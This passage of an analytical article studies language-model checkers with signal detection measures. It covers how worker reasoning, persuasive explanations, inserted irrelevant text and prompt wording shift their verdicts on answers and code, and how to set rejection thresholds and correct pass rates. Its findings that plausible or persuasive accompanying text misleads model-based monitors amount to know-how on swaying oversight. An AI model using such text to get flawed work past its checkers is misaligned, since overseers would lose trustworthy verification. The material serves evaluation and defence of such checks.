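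These falls in d′ aren't good evidence of lost ability either, because of the ceiling problem described earlier. Suppose Qwen3-Next would catch 99% of errors in the long run without a trace. If the trace only lowered its threshold, enough to raise F from 58% to 96%, the hit rate would rise to about 99.995%. If the trace only made sound recommendations look more suspect, the hit rate would stay at 99%. A test with 57 flawed recommendations is too small to distinguish these two hit rates.

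Either the checker needed less evidence to reject a sound recommendation, or the same sound recommendations now seemed more likely to be flawed. Both produce more false alarms, and because the hit rate is at ceiling, the verdicts don't show which occurred. If the evidence distributions for sound and flawed recommendations had unequal widths, even a measurable change in d′ would be hard to interpret.

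The checkers' reasons offer some indirect evidence about whether Qwen3-Next could tell the versions apart. The checkers named the broken criterion in 98.1% of all hits, so Qwen3-Next must have named it in at least 90% of its own, even if every wrong reason in the study came from that model. It evidently wasn't just rejecting at random. But this doesn't prove that it could tell the versions apart, because it may have named the same criterion when it rejected the sound version. Without labels, the complaint about the $80 meal could seem to count against Le Sel too.

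### Why checkers rejected sound recommendations

Chen and colleagues had two language models sort the reasons for all 934 false alarms into categories. The two models agreed closely, and two people who sorted a sample of 103 reasons mostly agreed with them. Converting the published percentages into approximate counts shows what the labels changed:

| Stated reason for rejecting a sound recommendation | Without labels | With labels |
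|---|---|---|
| Can't tell which restaurant a review describes | 360 | 0 |
| No review confirms that a criterion is met | 60 | 170 |
| A review counts against the recommendation | 170 | 160 |
| Other | A few | 10 |
| Total | 592 | 342 |

Labels eliminated the most common reason for rejection, but rejections for lack of confirmation nearly tripled, so the total fell by only 250. Perhaps some checkers that could no longer cite missing labels still required positive proof of every criterion and rejected for lack of it. MiniMax and Qwen3-Next also cited lack of confirmation more often as the trace grew longer, even with labels. These reasons are the models' own accounts of their decisions, and the true causes may differ.

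Chen and colleagues also treat the effect of labels as a change in the criterion. It seems more natural to expect a change in d′, because a label is evidence. If a label shows that the $80 meal was at Chateau West, the checker has a reason to reject Chateau West and no longer has that reason to reject Le Sel. The calculated d′ is higher with labels (3.1 instead of 2.2 for Qwen3-Next without a trace), but the ceiling makes this figure unreliable too.

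Qwen3-Next's confidence ratings were the least useful for spotting false alarms. It reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a sound recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so sending its low-confidence verdicts to a person would miss nearly all of its false alarms. Gemma's ratings were more useful, averaging 75.6 for false alarms and 91.3 for correct acceptances. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap (66.1 and 79.8), while MiniMax's gap was only 6.6 points.

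Graded scores could help settle the question about d′, as an earlier section explained, but Qwen3-Next's confidence ratings may be too uniform for that.

As mentioned earlier, the study also lacked filler text of the same length as the traces and included no concealed errors.

### Explanations for answers about images

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, partly filled both gaps, and their results suggest the opposite. They had 14 models check answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The main test had 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. A worker model, GPT-5.4 mini, supplied a plain justification, step-by-step reasoning or a deliberately persuasive argument, always in favour of the answer shown. The checker had to look at the image to find the errors, whereas the restaurant task laid them out in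 text.

On average, a plain justification cut the hit rate from 42.4% to 29.7% and the false-alarm rate from 23.3% to 12.6%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the checkers also accepted more correct answers, which nearly made up for the extra wrong ones they accepted.

There were also two controls. One was generic text in the form of an explanation but with nothing specific to the question, and the other was the reasoning for a different question from the same field. The table gives the average change in c compared with no explanation. (Cai and colleagues use the opposite sign for c, so the signs here are reversed, and positive values mean less readiness to reject.)

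| Text supplied with the answer | Change in c |
|---|---|
| Plain justification | +0.39 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.45 |
| Persuasive argument | +0.39 |
| Generic text | −0.08 |
| Reasoning for a different question | −0.95 |

The generic text had little effect, so length alone can't explain the shift towards acceptance. To have that effect, the text had to support the particular answer. Reasoning about a different question made all 14 checkers more inclined to reject, and their false-alarm rate rose by 30.7 points on average, although the answers hadn't changed.

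Average d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09 with the three supportive explanations, and the intervals included zero. The average hides differences between checkers, which show up when the usual formulas are applied to the published rates for a plain justification:

| Checker | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42% → 10% | 19% → 5% | 0.7 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% → 68% | 10% → 11% | 1.6 → 1.7 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
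| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% → 39% | 23% → 17% | 0.2 → 0.7 | 0.7 → 0.6 |

InternVL3.5-8B became far more lenient when given the explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest d′ of the three models, barely changed. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so the explanation may have helped it. However, with a test of this size, the change in its d′ has a margin of error of about 0.6 if the verdicts are independent.

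Most of these checkers were poor at the task. Their average rates without an explanation correspond to a d′ of about 0.5, and the models could answer just 52% of the questions correctly themselves. A checker that can't read the chart has little besides the explanation to base its judgment on. But the effect persisted on a task the checkers did better at, which was identifying objects in another set of images. With a plain justification, the average hit rate fell from 73% to 57.5% and the false-alarm rate fell from 13.7% to 4.0%. Based on those averages, d′ rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 and c from about 0.2 to 0.8.

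On easy questions, which the checkers answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive arguments still lowered the average hit rate from 84% to 77%. All the answers being checked in that set were wrong, so the result can't show whether the threshold or discriminability changed.

On average, the 41 persuasive techniques had no additional effect. Explanations that other models rated as more rhetorical did not lower the hit rate any further. *Threats* and a technique that just packed in information lowered it by about the same amount (15.2 and 14.4 points). More generally, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that model-based checkers tend to accept outputs, though not always, and that simple added text can often mislead them.

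The way a system presents an explanation can also affect how checkers judge the answer. When the answer and the explanation formed one continuous response, checkers raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate. In the object task, a red box around the object named in the answer cut the hit rate by a further 7 points, even though the box often marked the wrong object.

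Cai and colleagues also told 10 of the checkers to judge conservatively even when an argument was persuasive. This raised the hit rate by a relative 25%, but the effect varied widely between models. The share of wrong answers caught rose by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and fell by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B.

### The worker model's own reasoning

In text tasks, too, the same kind of explanation can move different checkers in opposite directions. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, gave ten models a question and an answer, with or without the reasoning that the worker model had written before answering. In one test, the worker model was Qwen3-8B, which correctly answered only 23.2% of 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

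Tu and colleagues report the two kinds of mistake as shares of all 500 answers. Dividing by the number of wrong or right answers gives H and F, from which d′ and c follow. This table shows five of the ten checkers, without and with the reasoning:

| Checker | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 1.4 | 58% → 33% |
| GLM4-Z1-32B | 81% → 43% | 25% → 15% | 1.5 → 0.9 | −0.1 → 0.6 | 79% → 53% |
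| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 1.7 → 1.5 | 0.4 → 0.2 | 74% → 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.5 → 1.4 | 0.6 → 0.0 | 63% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 | 0.4 → −0.6 | 76% → 84% |

Weaker models, such as Qwen3-8B, accepted far more answers once they saw the reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected more answers and became more accurate. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong checkers can use the reasoning as evidence to find errors they had missed.

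The calculated d′ doesn't support that conclusion. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, d′ fell by 0.3, within its margin of error of about 0.45, while c fell by 1.0, far outside its margin. The model became more accurate mainly because it rejected answers more readily and 77% of the answers were wrong. If half the answers had been right, the same hit and false-alarm rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%. GLM4-Z1-32B did seem to lose discriminability, as its d′ fell by 0.7 with a margin of error of about 0.4.

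When most answers in a test are right, a checker that becomes more willing to accept answers can gain accuracy while catching fewer errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. When the same model checked them, its accuracy rose from 75% to 95% once it saw the reasoning. But it then accepted 99% of the answers and caught only 13% of the 30 or so wrong ones, down from about 60%.

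Strong checkers may reject more answers when they see the reasoning because they find faults in it that don't affect the answer. The worker model can make a factual slip and still reach the right answer, and a checker that rejects the answer because of the slip raises a false alarm. Reasoning raises d′ only if its visible faults separate wrong answers from right ones better than the answers alone do. However, when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, all the checkers, including the strong ones, accepted more answers with the reasoning than without it.

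Tu and colleagues also inserted irrelevant true statements into the reasoning, such as the length of Earth's orbit. With four such statements at the start, GPT-4o accepted 18% of the answers instead of 49%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 1% instead of 24%. Since 45% of the answers in this test were correct, DeepSeek-V3.1 must have rejected at least 98% of the correct ones. When the statements came at the end instead, GPT-4o still accepted 39% of the answers.

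### What this means for documentation

Neither prediction holds for all of these results. Text that doesn't belong with the output makes checkers reject more, and a coherent case for an answer makes many checkers accept more. The restaurant traces were also coherent but led to more rejections. One likely reason is that they consisted mostly of claims that checks had taken place, with no reference to anything in the reviews. The prompt also included an instruction to verify claims against the evidence, so each unsupported claim may have counted against the recommendation. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differ in their models, prompts and tasks.

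A checker's initial bias doesn't predict the direction of the change. Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with similar values of c, about 0.5 and 0.4, but the worker model's reasoning moved them in opposite directions. The restaurant checkers, however, already leaned towards rejecting and moved further that way, and most of the image checkers leaned towards accepting and became more lenient.

If a checker proves susceptible, Chen and colleagues suggest removing the worker model's account before the checker sees it, or replacing it with a short summary. They also suggest having one model verify the trace and another judge the output, so that the account can't influence the verdict on the output. They didn't test any of these arrangements, and removing the whole account could discard useful evidence.

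A developer would do better to keep the parts that help the checker test the output, such as labels that connect each piece of evidence to what it describes, and remove claims that the work is correct or that somebody has checked it. For code, that might mean keeping the test output and the requirement a change is meant to satisfy, but removing a comment that says the function handles all edge cases. None of these studies tested code comments or descriptions of changes, so a developer would need to measure their effect by giving the checker correct and flawed versions of the same code, each with and without them.

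Checkers' verdicts depend on how much material they review, as well as on the text that accompanies it. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that reviewing longer stretches of planned actions at once made checkers more likely to reject, but no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

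## Asking the checker to explain its verdict

Checkers can also be asked to explain their own verdicts. A checker reads the worker model's explanation before it decides, but its own explanation can affect the verdict only if it writes the explanation first. Many prompts ask for the verdict first and the reasons afterwards, and even then, asking for reasons can change how often a checker rejects.

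### Three prompts for reviewing code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program and asked whether the program met the requirement. They used over 700 tasks from the public benchmarks HumanEval (164 tasks), MBPP (about 530) and QuixBugs (40). Each task had a correct program and a buggy one. The models couldn't run the code.

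Each checker judged every program under three prompts. One asked only for a verdict. Another asked for a verdict and then a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program, in that order.

Jin and Chen count acceptance as the positive response, so their "false negative rate" is F and their "false positive rate" is the miss rate, 1 − H. In the table, each cell gives the percentage with the verdict-only prompt, then with an explanation, then with an explanation and a fix. (GPT-4o's final hit rates on MBPP and QuixBugs come from the baseline of a later experiment in the same paper.)

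| Checker | HumanEval H | HumanEval F | MBPP H | MBPP F | QuixBugs H | QuixBugs F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98, 100, 100 | 26, 59, 73 | 96, 100, 100 | 36, 74, 88 | 89, 95, 95 | 35, 45, 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98, 99, 99 | 26, 34, 36 | 93, 93, 95 | 59, 56, 62 | 95, 98, 98 | 40, 40, 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91, 93, 95 | 26, 23, 34 | 90, 89, 92 | 35, 35, 40 | 78, 78, 83 | 25, 23, 33 |
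| Llama-3.1-8B | 83, 93, 94 | 57, 87, 84 | 96, 100, 98 | 75, 92, 88 | 73, 95, 70 | 53, 88, 78 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93, 85, 95 | 36, 31, 49 | 95, 93, 96 | 61, 48, 74 | 60, 60, 73 | 40, 33, 63 |

All five models wrongly rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs even when they only had to answer yes or no. Asking for an explanation raised F sharply for GPT-4o and Llama, but lowered it for Mistral on all three benchmarks. Compared with asking for an explanation, the fullest prompt raised F on all three benchmarks for every model except Llama.

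For GPT-4o, the fullest prompt was worse than the verdict-only prompt unless missed bugs do far more harm than false alarms. On MBPP, GPT-4o caught about 19 more bugs with the fullest prompt but wrongly rejected 267 more correct programs, or about 14 extra false alarms for each extra bug caught.

### Did the threshold move?

These values of d′ and c are calculated from the HumanEval rates with the log-linear correction. The paper does not report them.

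| Checker | d′: verdict only → explanation → explanation and fix | c: same order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.55 → 2.53 → 2.13 | −0.65 → −1.48 → −1.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.55 → 2.57 → 2.72 | −0.65 → −0.88 → −1.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.00 → 2.16 → 1.98 | −0.35 → −0.35 → −0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 → 0.38 → 0.53 | −0.56 → −1.29 → −1.26 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.83 → 1.53 → 1.66 | −0.56 → −0.28 → −0.80 |

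GPT-4o's threshold clearly moved, because it rejected more programs of both kinds. It is unclear whether its d′ also changed, because it caught all 164 bugs with both richer prompts. That result is consistent with an unchanged d′ of 2.55, since with F at 73% the model would then miss only about one bug in 1,300. But the lower limit on d′ under the fullest prompt is about 1.5, so d′ may have fallen moderately.

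Llama's results are easier to interpret because its hit rate was further from 100%. Asking for an explanation lowered c by 0.72, with a margin of error of about 0.24 if the verdicts are independent. d′ fell by 0.38, which is within its margin of about 0.48, and on MBPP it rose slightly, from 1.13 to 1.20. So the explanation prompt made Llama much more likely to reject programs, but there is no good evidence that it changed discriminability. On QuixBugs, Llama rejected a larger share of the correct programs than of the buggy ones with the fullest prompt, though with 40 of each that could be due to chance.

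The prompts had little effect on Claude and Gemini. Claude's c fell by 0.36 on HumanEval, just inside its margin of error, and by only about 0.1 on MBPP. Gemini's c went from −0.43 to −0.58 on MBPP while d′ stayed at about 1.7, which suggests that its threshold shifted slightly. On both of the larger benchmarks, Mistral became more lenient when asked for an explanation and stricter when also asked for a fix.

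Jin and Chen describe richer prompts as moving the decision boundary, and for most of these models that seems right. The size of the effect may not carry over to the newer models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released since this study. The rates also vary between measurements of the same model. In an earlier version, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), GPT-4o wrongly rejected 48% of the correct HumanEval programs with the verdict-only prompt, compared with 26% in the 2026 version. The rate rose with richer prompts in both versions.

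### How a later explanation can affect an earlier verdict

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. Under the two more detailed prompts, the checker gives its verdict before the explanation and the fix, so the written reasons can't have caused the extra rejections. The request for an explanation and a fix could have, because it comes before the verdict.

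A request for a fix may suggest that something needs fixing. In the fullest prompt, the checker has to explain and correct the program only "if your answer was NO". A bias toward shorter answers would therefore make it accept more often, but most of these models accepted less often. Perhaps the instructions about faults make the task resemble the many training examples in which somebody presents broken code and asks for help, though the experiment can't test this.

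The prompts also differ in more than how much they ask the checker to write. Jin and Chen say that only the required outputs differ, but their paper prints only the fullest template. That template gives the checker the role of a senior software engineer who specialises in code review, and tells it to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints. If the shorter prompts lacked the role or that instruction, the missing part could account for some of the effect. The main question is also worded slightly differently. The paper describes the verdict-only prompt as asking whether the code "meets" the requirement, while the template asks whether the code "satisfies" it.

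The middle prompt asks for an explanation whatever the verdict, but the fullest asks for one only after a rejection. The rise in F between them could therefore come from the fix, from the one-sided request for an explanation, or from both.

Jin and Chen acknowledge that a prompt can imply stricter review criteria and that they tested only one wording of each prompt. Wording alone can have a large effect. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a model looked for errors in pieces of reasoning. When the prompt also included an instruction to check for missing premises, the model found more of them, but its false-alarm rate on error-free reasoning rose from 20% to 50%, and it became worse at detecting other kinds of error.

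An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the role and question the same, always asking for the verdict first, and varying only which verdicts the checker must then explain: none, all, only rejections, or only acceptances. If checkers reject more because they expect to have to find faults, F should rise most when only rejections need explaining. If any demand for justification makes a checker strict, F should rise in all three conditions that require an explanation.

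### The reasons checkers give for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs into 12 categories, with one main reason for each. Four of them covered 87% of the explanations:

| Stated reason | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 2,018 | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the task never stated | 589 | 14.1% |
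| The code mishandles a boundary, for example by using < instead of ≤ | 553 | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the checker misread | 492 | 11.7% |

Complaints about slow code, poor style and rounding made up only a small part of the rest. So these checkers were mostly claiming that working programs would give wrong results, rather than enforcing good practice that nobody had asked for. The largest category isn't very informative, because it includes many broad claims that the logic is faulty, often with no input on which the program would fail.

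*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) also found that models underrated correct code written by people. 19% of the wrong rejections were caused by misunderstood code statements. Some checkers objected to code elements they couldn't see, such as parts of the standard Java library.

In Jin and Chen's prompts, the verdict came first, so the checker was explaining a decision it had already written down. Its explanations may not describe what led to the verdict, and some do not support it. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare each explanation with its verdict, without judging the code. In 93% of the 61 contradictions GPT-4o produced as a checker, it rejected a program and then wrote an explanation in favor of accepting it. In 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, it accepted a program and then described faults in it, as did Llama in 73% of its contradictions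 and Mistral in 72%.

A correct rejection doesn't show that the checker found the bug, either. A checker that rejects 73% of correct programs will also reject many buggy ones for faults they don't have. For correct rejections under the fullest prompt, GPT-4o compared each explanation with the benchmark's description of the bug. Depending on the checker and benchmark, 91% to 100% of the explanations matched the symptom, but only 38% to 75% matched the type of bug. The possible symptoms were few and general, such as incorrect output, so almost any claim that a program fails could match. In one example, a loop that should count a number's digits stopped when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The checker correctly predicted a wrong count, but described the fault as missing logic when the bug was a wrong value.

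### Running the proposed fix

A proposed fix can be more useful than an explanation, because it is possible to run it. Jin and Chen built a filter that takes each rejection with a fix and runs both the original program and the fixed one. It uses the benchmark's own tests and extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement. The results decide whether the rejection stands:

| Original program | Fixed program | Final verdict |
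|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the extra tests | Accept, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Accept, because the fix broke a working program |
| Fails | Passes | Reject, because the fix repaired a real fault |
| Fails | Fails | Go back to the benchmark's tests and let the checker judge again, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keep the original verdict |

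The filter removed most of the false alarms. Averaged over the five checkers, F under the fullest prompt fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. Misses rose in most cases, but by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

The published HumanEval rates imply that Claude's d′ rose from 2.1 to 3.2 and its c from −1.0 to −0.2. Llama's d′ rose from 0.7 to 2.1 and its c from −1.3 to −0.5. Unlike changing the prompt, the filter greatly improved discriminability, which makes sense because running the programs supplies evidence the checker didn't have.

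Much of that evidence came from tests that an ordinary reviewer may not have. The correct programs are the benchmarks' reference solutions, which should pass the benchmarks' own tests. Running those tests on every program, without a language model, would probably have separated correct programs from buggy ones better than any checker did. The results therefore show how well the filter works when good tests already exist, although Jin and Chen set out to study review without them. They don't report how the filter performs with only the tests that GPT-4o wrote, which a developer with no test suite would have to rely on.

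Those extra tests may also explain why false alarms remained. GPT-4o's F on MBPP was still 40% after filtering, even though the reference solutions should pass the benchmark's tests. Like some of the benchmark tests described earlier, a model-written test can be too strict and fail a correct program. Jin and Chen attribute the extra misses on QuixBugs to tests that cover too little.

The filter examines only programs the checker rejected, so it can't catch bugs in programs the checker accepted. Yet Gemini's miss rate on HumanEval fell from 7.8% to 6.4% after filtering. The procedure as described could not have caused that drop, so the two sets of results must differ for some other reason, perhaps ordinary variation between runs.

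### Reasoning before the verdict

A checker that reasons first can use that reasoning to reach its verdict. Mahmud compared the two orders on the circuit-design benchmark described earlier. The default prompt asked for the verdict and then the reason. The alternative asked for the reason first and also told the checker to trace the signals, operators and timing step by step.

In 15 replies to the default prompt, a checker gave its verdict, worked through the circuit and then reached the opposite conclusion. Gemma 4, for example, called an XNOR module correct and then wrote that it was really an XOR and therefore buggy. When the checkers gave their reason before the verdict, they got all 15 right.

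Mahmud also tested the tracing instruction separately from the position of the verdict, on three of the models. Adding the instruction while leaving the verdict first tripled the length of the replies and lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point on average, so longer reasoning didn't help when it came after the verdict. These accuracy figures don't separate discriminability (d′) from response bias (c), but a checker that corrects its own contradictions is using evidence it would otherwise leave unused.

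Models can still be too ready to reject correct code when they give their reasons before the verdict. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash write feedback on a program, classify it as correct or incorrect, and then correct the code if necessary. With the problem description in the prompt, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 58% of the correct HumanEval solutions and Gemini 33%. With Jin and Chen's fullest prompt, which asked for the verdict first, the rates on the same benchmark were 73% and 34%. The difference for GPT-4o may not come from the order, because the prompts also differ in other ways, including an instruction from Cihan and colleagues to consider edge cases.

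Cihan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini on 492 programs written by older coding tools, 258 of which were incorrect. GPT-4o classified 68.5% correctly and Gemini 63.9%. GPT-4o more often rejected correct programs, while Gemini more often accepted incorrect ones. The researchers did not run a version of the test without feedback, so the results can't show whether writing the feedback helped.

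*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of models' performance with and without reasoning before the verdict. The models had to detect unsafe text and answers that the supplied documents didn't support. They included ordinary language models, models built to reason by default and models trained specifically for these tasks. The researchers used the probability that the model assigned to each label as a suspicion score, rather than relying only on the verdicts, so they could compare hit rates at different thresholds.

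Reasoning generally raised accuracy at the default threshold but lowered the hit rate when the threshold was strict enough to keep false alarms at 1%. For example, a version of Llama-3-8B trained to detect unsafe text caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts with reasoning at the default threshold and wrongly flagged 15.3% of the safe ones, averaged over nine datasets. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught only 13.8%, whereas the same kind of detector without reasoning caught 40.0%.

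With reasoning, the detector's performance converts to a d′ of about 1.8 at the default threshold and 1.2 at the strict one. These values are rough because they pool several datasets, but they show why one d′ isn't enough to tell whether reasoning helps. The ROC curves with and without reasoning cross, so whether to use reasoning depends on how many false alarms are tolerable.

Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to overconfidence. They stopped the reasoning after each token and measured the probability of each label. For one safe text, the probability of "unsafe" climbed from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. It also climbed, on average, across the texts that the models wrongly flagged. After reasoning, most scores lay below 0.1 or above 0.9, and wrong verdicts were often as confident as right ones, so a stricter threshold can't remove the false alarms without also losing many hits.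 Without reasoning, the scores were more moderate, particularly for the mistakes.

Asking models to state their confidence in words was worse. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, models using stated confidence caught nothing on several datasets, although reasoning improved the results slightly. Combining the probability scores from the two modes kept most of the advantages of both but required running the checker twice.

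A higher reasoning setting doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found that raising a model's reasoning effort from low to high made no measurable difference to how well it checked claims against documents. But the prompt forbade reasoning in the reply, and the median reported reasoning rose only from 0 to 21 tokens. Conversely, a model that reasons by default may work through a program before writing its verdict, even when the prompt asks for the verdict first. Experimenters who compare the two orders should therefore record how much each checker reasoned before its verdict, including any reasoning outside the visible reply.

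## Choosing a rejection threshold and correcting for it

A checker's d′ and c describe how it behaves, but they aren't enough to tell whether its threshold is well chosen. That also depends on how common errors are in the outputs it checks, and on how harmful it is to miss an error compared with rejecting a correct output.

### The cheapest threshold

Suppose a share p of the outputs is flawed. Rejecting an output with suspicion score x is cheaper on average than accepting it when

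P(flawed, given x) × cost of a miss > P(sound, given x) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the output is flawed equal the prior odds, p/(1 − p), times the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the flawed curve at x divided by the height of the sound curve. So the checker should reject whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

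When the two bell curves are equally wide and the zero point is midway between them, the likelihood ratio at x is e^(d′x). The best threshold is the point where this equals β:

c = ln β / d′

Landy derives the same rule, with d′/2 added because of his different zero point.

If a checker has a d′ of 2, flaws occur in 2% of outputs, and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, then β = 49 × 0.1 = 4.9 and c = ln(4.9)/2 = 0.79. At that threshold, the checker catches 58% of the flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 3.6% of the sound ones. In 1,000 outputs, it makes about 12 hits and 36 false alarms, so only a quarter of its rejections are correct.

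Any other threshold would lead to a greater total loss, even though those figures look poor. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 10, the mistakes in 1,000 outputs add up to 119 units. With the threshold at the midpoint, they would add up to 187, only slightly less than the 200 from accepting everything unchecked.

The table gives the best threshold for the same checker in other streams:

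| Share flawed | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Best c | H | F | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% | 69% |
| 2% | 10 | 0.79 | 58% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 2% | 200 | −0.70 | 96% | 38% | 5% |
| 20% | 10 | −0.46 | 93% | 29% | 44% |

When errors are rare but serious, their rarity favours a high threshold, but the harm from missing one favours a low threshold. Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners, who almost never see a bomb but must not miss one, and adds that people are bad at finding the best threshold when signals are this rare. Language models may be no better, since stating the base rate in the prompt moved most of them too little or too far in the German text study described earlier.

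Because the formula divides by d′, a weaker checker needs a more extreme threshold. With d′ = 1 in the 2% stream, and a miss still ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best c is 1.59. The checker then catches only 14% of the errors, and its mistakes produce a total loss of 190 units, so it is hardly worth running.

The cost estimates needn't be exact. If the developer in that example used a ratio of 20 when the true one was 10, c would be 0.45, and mistakes would cost about 9% more than at the best threshold.

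Chen and colleagues apply the same kind of calculation to their procedural traces. Without evidence labels, a detailed trace cut the miss rate from 1.4% to 0% but raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 outputs, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, so the detailed trace is worth using only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only a tenth of the outputs were flawed, there would be 1.4 fewer misses and 189 more false alarms, and a miss would have to be at least 135 times as bad.

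Even the figure of 15 is uncertain, because it depends on the four extra hits mentioned earlier. If the true miss rate with a detailed trace were 1%, which a run of 285 hits doesn't quite rule out, the break-even ratio on the evenly split outputs would be about 50.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

Developers often use the share of outputs a checker accepts as a measure of the worker model's quality. A biased checker distorts that figure. Take the lenient checker from the section on strictness, with H = 0.25 and F = 0.04, and suppose that 60% of the outputs are sound. It accepts

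0.60 × 0.96 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.876

or about 88% of them, and a third of the outputs it accepts are flawed. Anyone who knows H and F can work backwards:

share sound = [pass rate − (1 − H)] / (H − F) = (0.876 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.60

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for the share of flawed outputs, (rejection rate − F) / (H − F), under the assumption that H is greater than F.

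Dividing by H − F magnifies errors in the pass rate. This checker's pass rate can only run from 75%, when every output is flawed, to 96%, when every output is sound. Those 21 points correspond to the full range from 0 to 100% in the corrected figure, so each point of error in the pass rate becomes almost 5 points after correction. Rounding 87.6% to 88% changes the corrected figure from 60% to 62%. If H − F were 0.05, each point would become 20. If H equalled F, the pass rate would be the same whatever the quality of the outputs, so it couldn't be used to estimate that quality.

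The corrected figure therefore needs a margin of error, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to calculate one. Let A be the pass rate on n outputs, s the corrected share of sound outputs, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of flawed and sound outputs that people labelled in order to measure H and F. Then

Var(s) = [A(1 − A)/n + (1 − s)² H(1 − H)/n₁ + s² F(1 − F)/n₂] / (H − F)²

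The published interval also includes minor adjustments for small samples. With 1,000 checked outputs and 100 labelled outputs of each kind, the lenient checker's corrected figure is 60% ± 22 points. Checking more outputs barely narrows this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled ones. Labelling 200 random outputs from the stream and ignoring the checker would give 60% ± 7 points.

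For a checker with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10, the same 200 labels give ± 6.5 points with 1,000 checked outputs and ± 5 with an unlimited number. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if the checker's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% for the correction to beat direct labelling, and lower still if the share of sound outputs is far from half. None of the seven models they assessed this way was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

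In 10,000 simulated evaluations with H = 0.7 and F = 0.1, intervals around the corrected pass rate contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected pass rate almost never did, except where the two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

The correction assumes that H and F are the same in the labelled set as in the stream. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly it can fail when they aren't. Two worker models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large checked the answers. H − F was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was really the more accurate by 4.8 points:

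| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one H and F for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate H and F | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting the raw result with the same H and F for both models increased its error and gave a misleadingly narrow interval. Measuring H and F separately for each model removed this false precision, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

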